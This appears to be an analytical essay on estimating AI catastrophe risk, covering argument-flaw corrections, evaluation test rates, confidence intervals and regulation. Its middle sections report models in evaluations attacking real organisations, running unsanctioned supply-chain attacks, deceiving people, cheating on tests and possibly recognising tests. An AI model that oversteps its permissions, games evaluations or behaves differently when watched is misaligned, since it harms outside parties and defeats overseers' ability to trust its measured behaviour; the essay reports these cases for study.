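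According to Ord and colleagues, correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes a moderate probability, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound, but few arguments about the future of AI are. Suppose someone accepts the 5% that Carlsmith derives from six premises, but sees a 30% chance that the premises miss something important and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. Her credence in catastrophe should be 9.5%. This correction is for numbers that come straight from an argument. A forecaster's credence may already include doubts about her own reasoning, and correcting it again would count those doubts twice.

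### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail at several points. Ord and colleagues separate its theory (the general background knowledge), its model (the way someone applies the theory to the case) and its calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

A claim can be good enough to use without being true. Newton's mechanics is, strictly speaking, false, but astronomers can use it to predict where an asteroid will go.

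Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age failed because its theory was incomplete. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

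Mistakes of that last kind are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that people who estimate risks make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. OpenAI's comparison of predicted and observed misbehaviour contained such a mistake, the miscopied rate that moved its main p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

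The chances of error add up over a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists estimated the risk that it would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the planet into more of itself. They used an argument with about 30 steps and put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

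Their argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that we would observe the same thing even if such disasters were common, because only people on surviving planets can observe anything. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to mean that the danger is greater, and P(X given not-A) can be very small.

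Most arguments about AI catastrophe involve little calculation. Anyone can check in a minute that Carlsmith's six numbers were multiplied correctly. The doubts are about the theory, such as whether capable systems tend to seek power, and about the model, such as whether six steps describe the ways a catastrophe could happen. Errors in the theory or the model are also the ones whose frequency is hardest to estimate.

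### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues say that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about its argument is likely to raise the estimate, because almost any other probability is higher. They agree that in general such doubt could just as well lower an estimate.

Another objection is that no safety argument could ever be sufficient, because some doubt always remains. But a second, independent argument can shrink that doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could produce dangerous black holes did something similar. First, they argued that such black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, black holes from a collider could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays (fast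 particles from space) were harmless, but only if black holes could shed their electric charge quickly. Known physics suggests they can't. Third, even if they could, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that we can still see. This is a good way to build a safety case, but arguments by the same people, from the same field, may share a mistake.

A critic might also say that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply doesn't apply to an activity for which somebody has described a plausible mechanism.

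Finally, the paper itself might be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that it is, and readers should then take the report's one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure, so a reader who heavily doubts the method still seems to need most of the correction.

### A sealed test that was open

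AI companies test models for dangerous abilities in isolated environments, assuming that nothing a model does there can affect anyone outside. If that assumption is correct, the probability that a test harms anyone outside is zero.

Anthropic told Claude models in some cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and in July 2026 this turned out to be false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environment, the models did have internet access, and in six runs they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed 141,006 runs after a similar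 incident at OpenAI, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it saw the first signs. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time it published its account hadn't noticed anything.

More runs would not have made the tests safer, because every run depended on the same premise. We also can't use six in 141,006 as a general rate of such accidents, because four of the six came from the same mistake in the same exercise.

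The false premise also makes the results harder to interpret. When a model attacks a real company after its developer has told it that everything is simulated, the attack is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it would be if the model had correct information. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But one of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

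### Small rates and many uses

If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of failing on each use, someone who uses it 300 times has a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure and can reasonably ignore the risk. The company that runs the model should expect ten failures over a million independent uses, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

The expected number is the rate multiplied by the number of uses:

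expected failures = n × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Both calculations are correct only if the stated rate holds in real use. Calculator hacking occurred at 21 times the rate OpenAI predicted. If the one-in-100,000 rate were too low by the same factor, the million uses would produce 210 failures.

The second formula also requires independence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a hidden flaw. The model fails once in 1,000 uses if it has the flaw and never fails otherwise. Her probability that the next use will fail is again one in 100,000, and her expected number of failures in a million uses is again ten. But she should now assign a 99% probability to no failures and a 1% probability to about 1,000.

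Ten failures may be only a nuisance if they are rude replies, but they could be a disaster for the owners if they are deleted company databases. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, which came to only 0.06% of the tasks. In a million similar tasks, we would expect about 630 flags.

Small risks accumulate over time in the same way. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, independent of other years, it has a 9.5% chance of happening within a century.

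### One model, several test rates

A test rate describes how a model behaved in a particular test, but it can be mistaken for a fixed property of the model, like its size. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's models would attack targets they had no permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

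These rates come from unusual conditions. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute gave Astra a cybersecurity evaluation before its public release. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no attack touched a real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Astra attacks somebody in ordinary conversations, or even in ordinary security work.

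Small changes to such a test can change the rate. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. There might have been far fewer attacks if a supervisor had answered "no". Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. In the AISI tests described in OpenAI's system card, clearer instructions cut the rate of attacks on outside targets from 12% to 0.4%.

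Task difficulty may also matter. AISI had an incident of its own in July, when agents went beyond the limits of its tests and some tried to deceive real people. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that faulty set-ups had led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and that AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

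Here are four rates for the same two models:

| What the testers counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Completed supply-chain attacks, simulated by AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Runs with actions outside the limits of AISI's July tests | not tested | 1 of 35 |
| Cheating on AISI's cybersecurity tasks | no figure | 12.6% |
| Serious flags in OpenAI's simulated coding work, per task | 0.06% | 0.13% |

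AISI published the July figure itself, and The Decoder reported the cheating figure, which includes shortcuts as well as forbidden actions. One run in 35 is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate from 0.07% to 15%, so it barely narrows down the true rate. The first and last rows rank the two models in opposite orders. Astra looks more than four times as dangerous as Sol in one and half as dangerous in the other.

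OpenAI concludes from its own evaluations that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. AISI's result can also be true, because the two organisations tested different situations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that even within the coding simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol in total but more for searching for credentials (passwords and access keys). A company that plans to use either model should look for the test closest to its own use and check which behaviour the testers counted.

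AISI names evaluation awareness, which it calls simulation awareness, as the main limitation of its results. Evaluation awareness could also distort comparisons between successive models. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. If a later model misbehaves less often in a test, the lower rate alone doesn't show whether the model has become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

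### What an interval leaves out

Careful testers give a range with their estimate, but the range doesn't always cover everything that could be wrong, though readers often assume it does. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June shows how much a range can leave out.

METR wanted to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. It could count those attempts in three ways:

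| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest estimate, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Someone who saw only the top row might think there was a 95% chance that the right answer was between 5 and 40 hours, but both of the other estimates fall outside that range. The interval accounts for the limited data, assuming that cheating counts as failure, but not for doubt about whether it should.

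None of the treatments is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success measures how well the model finds loopholes as well as how well it writes software. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the second interval is so wide. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not show which row to use.

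METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more if future models misbehaved openly much less often, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

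A confidence interval can mislead even if every run succeeds. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed an AISI exercise in all 12 runs. That result puts the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. But a set-up error had placed the model further inside the simulated network than AISI intended, so the 78% applies to an easier exercise than the one AISI designed. The statistics could not have revealed the error because all 12 runs began with the same head start.

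### Forecasts that depend on what people do

As Ord and colleagues note, people can avoid the risk from a particle collider, unlike the risk from an asteroid, by not switching the machine on. Any forecast of harm from a technology includes a forecast of what people will do about it.

The person in the earlier example puts the overall risk from AI at 14% because she expects 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate strictly. A minister who hears "14%" and concludes that the danger is fixed, so regulation is pointless, has misread the estimate. The person who made it expects strict regulation to cut the risk to a quarter of what it would be if governments did nothing.

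It is equally wrong to take comfort from a forecast that is low only because the forecaster expects somebody to act. If governments see the 14% and decide they needn't act, and the chance of strict regulation falls from 40% to 10%, the risk rises to 18.5%. A minister deciding whether to regulate needs the separate estimates of 5% with strict regulation and 20% without it. The 14% is more useful to someone with no influence over the decision, such as an insurer.

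Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the risk is 5% with regulation and 20% without it, and the probability that governments regulate is four times whatever risk a forecaster announces. If she announces 14%, the chance of regulation becomes 56% and the true risk 11.6%. She can allow for this by announcing 12.5%, which makes the chance of regulation 50% and the risk 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. In practice nobody knows this precisely how governments will react, so a forecaster does better to publish her estimates of the risk with and without regulation too.

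Forecasts are also harder to score when people act on them. If an engineer warns that a system has a 60% chance of causing an accident, and the company then withdraws it, the lack of an accident isn't evidence against her forecast, which was about what would happen if the company left the system running.

Test rates raise the same problem when people use them to predict disasters. Lohn cites a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. To estimate the probability of a nuclear strike from that figure, we would need to know how crises will develop, whether leaders will ask a machine for advice and how far they will follow it. AISI's 29.2% describes what Astra did with its cyber classifiers off, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become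 less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The rate of successful attacks in real use will depend partly on how well people maintain those defences.

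## Should governments act on these estimates?

A government can't avoid acting on some view of how dangerous AI is, since leaving the technology alone is also a decision. The dispute is about whether probabilities of extinction should influence that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use these forecasts to justify limits on what people may do. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work or as an aid to private companies.

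### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. They think a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to similar past cases, a theory that implies the number, or a record of good forecasts.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which data they use, which is good enough for setting a price. Extinction through AI has no past cases, and the choice between comparing it to extinct species and to industrial revolutions can change the estimate from 0.03% to 25%.

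Theory can support a probability estimate even when there are no past cases, as it does for asteroids. No asteroid has ever ended a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of when AGI might arrive, based on the assumption that it would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it is not evidence about whether people would lose control of AGI.

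A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill with elections or bankruptcies may not carry over to extinction, though they overstate how hard it is to catch someone who exaggerates small probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment among those who work on AI safety. A few elections would expose a bias towards incumbents in election forecasts, but there are no comparable results to expose a bias in extinction forecasts. They know of reasons why the estimates might be too low, but set these aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so have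 the burden of defending them.

Finally, they argue that a liberal democracy can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government forbids companies to publish the weights of their AI models (the numbers needed to run a copy). Researchers and small firms that depend on free models would lose a great deal, and the government would have to give them a better justification than an estimate from a forecasting tournament.

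### What the critics answer

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, soon replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", but a reader can't tell whether "negligible" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

The reply imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. If AI helped someone shut down the American power grid for a day, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand and the worried person to 10.2%. The worried person's estimate barely changes because she already thought such an attack 80% likely, while the sceptic had given it 1%. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten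 times his stated estimate. This mistake supports the reply's case, because nobody could have caught it if he had only called the risk negligible.

The reply also cites forecasts made before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A Foreign Policy article in mid-December said an attack was unlikely, and an Al Jazeera article on 9 February ruled one out. Meanwhile, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This shows how a numerical forecast can track changing evidence better than a set of opinion pieces. But it is a single success, chosen afterwards, and invasions have many precedents. The reply is less convincing when it suggests trusting people's views on extinction if they have been right about the pace of AI progress, because the 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and views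 about long-run risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim in their essay that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader made a simpler objection, asking how anyone can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and they might do so by describing how restrictions increase the risk, without giving a probability. But people who favour restrictions can also argue this way, so the unreliability of the estimates doesn't favour either side.

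Governments should not use these estimates as measurements, because there are no past cases and no tested theory to base them on. For example, no government should set a tax or an insurance premium for AI companies by multiplying a loss by 3%, the median estimate from AI experts in 2022. The estimates may still help to find out why people disagree, or to check whether a policy makes sense across the whole range of opinion.

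Bias is a reason to distrust the median estimate of a self-selected group. But the bias may not be upward in every group, since most participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The duty to justify rules to the public is the strongest of the five points, and more accurate forecasts wouldn't remove it. A minister who says only that experts put the risk at 3% gives people nothing to examine. She can meet the duty by explaining the reasons behind the number, so the objection is only to relying on the number alone. To some extent, the duty also applies to a decision not to regulate, because a company that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and reasonable people can reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Still, it seems fair to demand a stronger justification for a ban than for a duty to report accidents, because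 a ban imposes large and certain losses on identifiable people.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A policymaker may not need to know the probability very accurately. Suppose a precaution costs C and would entirely prevent a disaster that would cause a loss L. If p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, the expected loss it prevents is p × L. It is worth buying when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

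In 2023, two groups of forecasters discussed existential catastrophe for eight weeks and ended with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Two advisers might give those same probabilities for a disaster that would cost $1 trillion.

| Cost of the precaution | Cost ÷ loss | Adviser at 0.12% | Adviser at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | buy | buy |
| $10 billion | 1% | don't buy | buy |
| $300 billion | 30% | don't buy | don't buy |

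The sceptical adviser would pay up to $1.2 billion for the precaution and the worried one up to $200 billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 170, but a government has to choose between them only if the precaution costs between those two amounts.

This also helps make sense of Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, which is to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and would do some good even if AI posed no risk of extinction. The reader who objected to their essay added that a policy should also hold up if the risk is high. A government that adopted only policies that pay for themselves at zero risk would reject the $1 billion precaution in the table, although both advisers favour it.

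### What the simple rule leaves out

Few precautions remove a risk completely, and most have side effects. Let e be the share of the risk that a precaution removes and S the cost of its side effects, such as useful medical tools that arrive later. The threshold becomes:

p > (C + S) ÷ (e × L)

If the $1 billion precaution works only half the time, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the sceptical adviser changes his mind. If it also causes $1 billion of side effects, the threshold rises to 0.4%. The worried adviser would still buy it at 20 or even 40 times that threshold, so errors about effectiveness or side effects matter much more to people whose estimates are near the threshold.

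A precaution can also make the disaster more likely. A ban on publishing model weights, for instance, might prevent outside researchers from finding dangerous flaws. The government therefore needs to estimate the probability of disaster both with and without the policy. If the probability is higher with the policy, the policy isn't worth adopting, however little it costs. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that the probability without a policy has a clear meaning for AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies always put some effort into making their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concludes that probabilities are entirely useless here. That goes too far, because a government can compare a new rule with the rules and commercial habits that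 already exist.

The rule also assumes that the government must act now or never. Suppose a government puts the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 2%, for an expected loss of $20 billion, and a full precaution costs $10 billion. Buying it now is better than never buying it. But suppose also that research will show within a year whether the danger is real. There is a 20% chance that it is, in which case the probability of disaster is 10%, and otherwise the probability is zero. Waiting for the result cuts the government's expected spending on the precaution from $10 billion to $2 billion, but the disaster could happen in the meantime. Waiting is still cheaper unless more than 40% of the danger falls within that first year, because 40% of the $20 billion expected loss is the $8 billion saved.

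Waiting to take a precaution makes sense only if it will still be available later. A company that withholds a model's weights can publish them next year, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This gives governments a reason to be slower to allow an irreversible step than a reversible one when both are equally uncertain.

People disagree most about the size of the loss. If we value a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use to judge safety rules, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, about 700 times the world's yearly output. At that value, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify spending $80 billion. For someone who also counts a hundred future people for everyone now alive, it would justify about $8 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even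 a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost, whether or not the estimate is good.

That is a serious fault in the rule, but governments can partly avoid it. They have limited budgets to divide among several dangers. If two programmes both reduce the chance of extinction, governments can compare them without agreeing on how large the loss would be, because it is the same for both. A programme that lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points is ten times as good as one that costs the same and lowers it by 0.001. This comparison still requires estimates of how far each programme lowers the risk, and for AI those are at least as uncertain as estimates of the risk itself.

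### What the law requires

No government has based its AI rules on an agreed probability of extinction. Current rules mostly require companies to assess their own models and disclose the results, which costs far less than halting development.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring a numerical estimate. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk, but they may do so in words. The code's examples include a score of "moderate", the combination "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

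Under the code, a company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after adding a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is sensible, but few companies have records of that accuracy. The decision needn't depend on a probability, because companies are supposed to define their risk levels mainly by what a model can do. Each company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level it has reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

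The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions that rest on an unjustified estimate of such a risk. Under the code, the lack of data is a reason for companies to look further ahead by extrapolating from current trends in AI research and adoption.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the code requires "state of the art" estimation methods without specifying any, and that experts disagree about which methods qualify. They describe one proposal to replace vague thresholds with probabilities that would trigger an audit or a pause, and to calculate those probabilities from a network of causes. For now, companies mostly use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to describe the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon, and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a model provides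 it.

*California SB 53* (2025) sets a precise threshold for harm but none for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control.

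An event that kills 51 people is about 160 million times smaller than extinction, so the law doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom). Events near the law's threshold are common enough in other industries that insurers and engineers have relevant experience. But "foreseeable and material" could describe a 10% chance or a 0.01% chance, and large developers set their own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They have to publish those thresholds and a summary of each assessment.

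An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

The Californian law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This may give lawyers a reason to prefer words to numbers, since a company could later face questions about how it calculated "below 0.01%", but it would be hard to prove that "low" was false.

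### What "very low" commits a company to

Anthropic uses such words in its safety reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the model as "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". (Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had also rated Fable 5, its most capable public model, as very low risk. Opus 5 itself was rated "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

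These statements usefully rank the models, but "very low" by itself sets no upper limit on the risk. The risk can rise with each new model and still be "very low", and no single accident would prove the rating wrong. Suppose a company releases ten models with this rating, each with an independent risk. If "very low" means a 1% chance of disaster per model, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If it means one in 10,000, the chance is 0.1%. It is also unclear whether "very low" describes how likely the harm is or how much harm to expect. A 10% chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected loss, but few people would describe them the same way.

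Research on intelligence reports suggests that readers will interpret the same words as very different probabilities. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He then proposed a fixed range for each common phrase. When researchers asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on such phrases, the officers mostly agreed that "better than even" meant more than 50% but disagreed widely about others.

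Official definitions of probability terms help only if they suit the subject and people know them. British intelligence analysts use "remote chance" for anything up to 5%. That is fine for most political forecasts, but for a catastrophe it puts one in 20 and one in a billion under the same label. European drug regulators define a "very rare" side effect as one that affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. Dianne Berry and colleagues found that ordinary readers put the chance of such a side effect at a few per cent, which is hundreds of times too high.

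Numbers don't guarantee understanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who then led the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears, and they would prefer plain words from the start. But Khan's remark is a good argument for publishing the number, because it let people see how high a risk she still considered optimistic.

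A company could reasonably worry that a figure like 0.03% would suggest more knowledge than the company has. It can avoid this by giving a wide range, such as one in 100,000 to one in 200, and explaining its reasons. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published long Risk Reports that evaluate catastrophic risks based on its models' abilities and safeguards. Such reasoning is more informative than any adjective describing the risk, but a reader who accepts all of it still has to guess what probability it implies.

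The choice of words has mattered more since Anthropic changed its rules that month. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy listed the protections each level of ability would require to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause development, which Anthropic has since weakened. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, includes recommendations for how the whole industry could keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Outsiders could check fairly easily whether a required protection was in place, but they can't check whether a risk is low until someone defines "low".

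### What a usable estimate states

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, separate the probability of an event from confidence in that probability. They say confidence depends on how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. An estimate that a government can use should therefore come with an assessment of all three and an exact definition of what is being estimated.

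A forecast can seem more urgent than it is if governments don't check how its terms are defined. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question only asked whether a machine would match people in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

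Here is an invented estimate for a new model, using the Californian threshold for damage:

| Part of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The model materially contributes to a single cyberattack that causes over $1 billion of property damage |
| Period | The 12 months after release |
| Conditions | Customers use the model only through the developer's own service, with its filters on and no new tools |
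| Evidence | 2,000 simulated attacks, records of past cyberattacks, and the judgement of eight specialists, who disagree mainly about how many criminals would use the model |
| Range | 0.02% to 0.5%, with a best estimate of 0.1% |
| What would change it | The best estimate would rise to 1% if someone found a lasting way around the filters |

The last row lets a reader check that the estimate is consistent: the developer can't think a lasting way around the filters is more than 10% likely, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The European Commission's code similarly requires companies to list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and to update their report if one of them occurs. Companies must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities,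 so that a regulator can see how much depends on the safeguards.

The range shows which decisions the estimate can support. Suppose the attack would cost exactly $1 billion and each of three precautions would prevent it completely. A $100,000 precaution is worth buying even at 0.02%, and a $10 million one isn't worth buying even at 0.5%. A $1 million precaution is worth buying only if the probability is above 0.1%, which is within the range. Before deciding on that one, the regulator should ask for a better estimate of how many criminals would use the model, because the specialists disagree most about that number.
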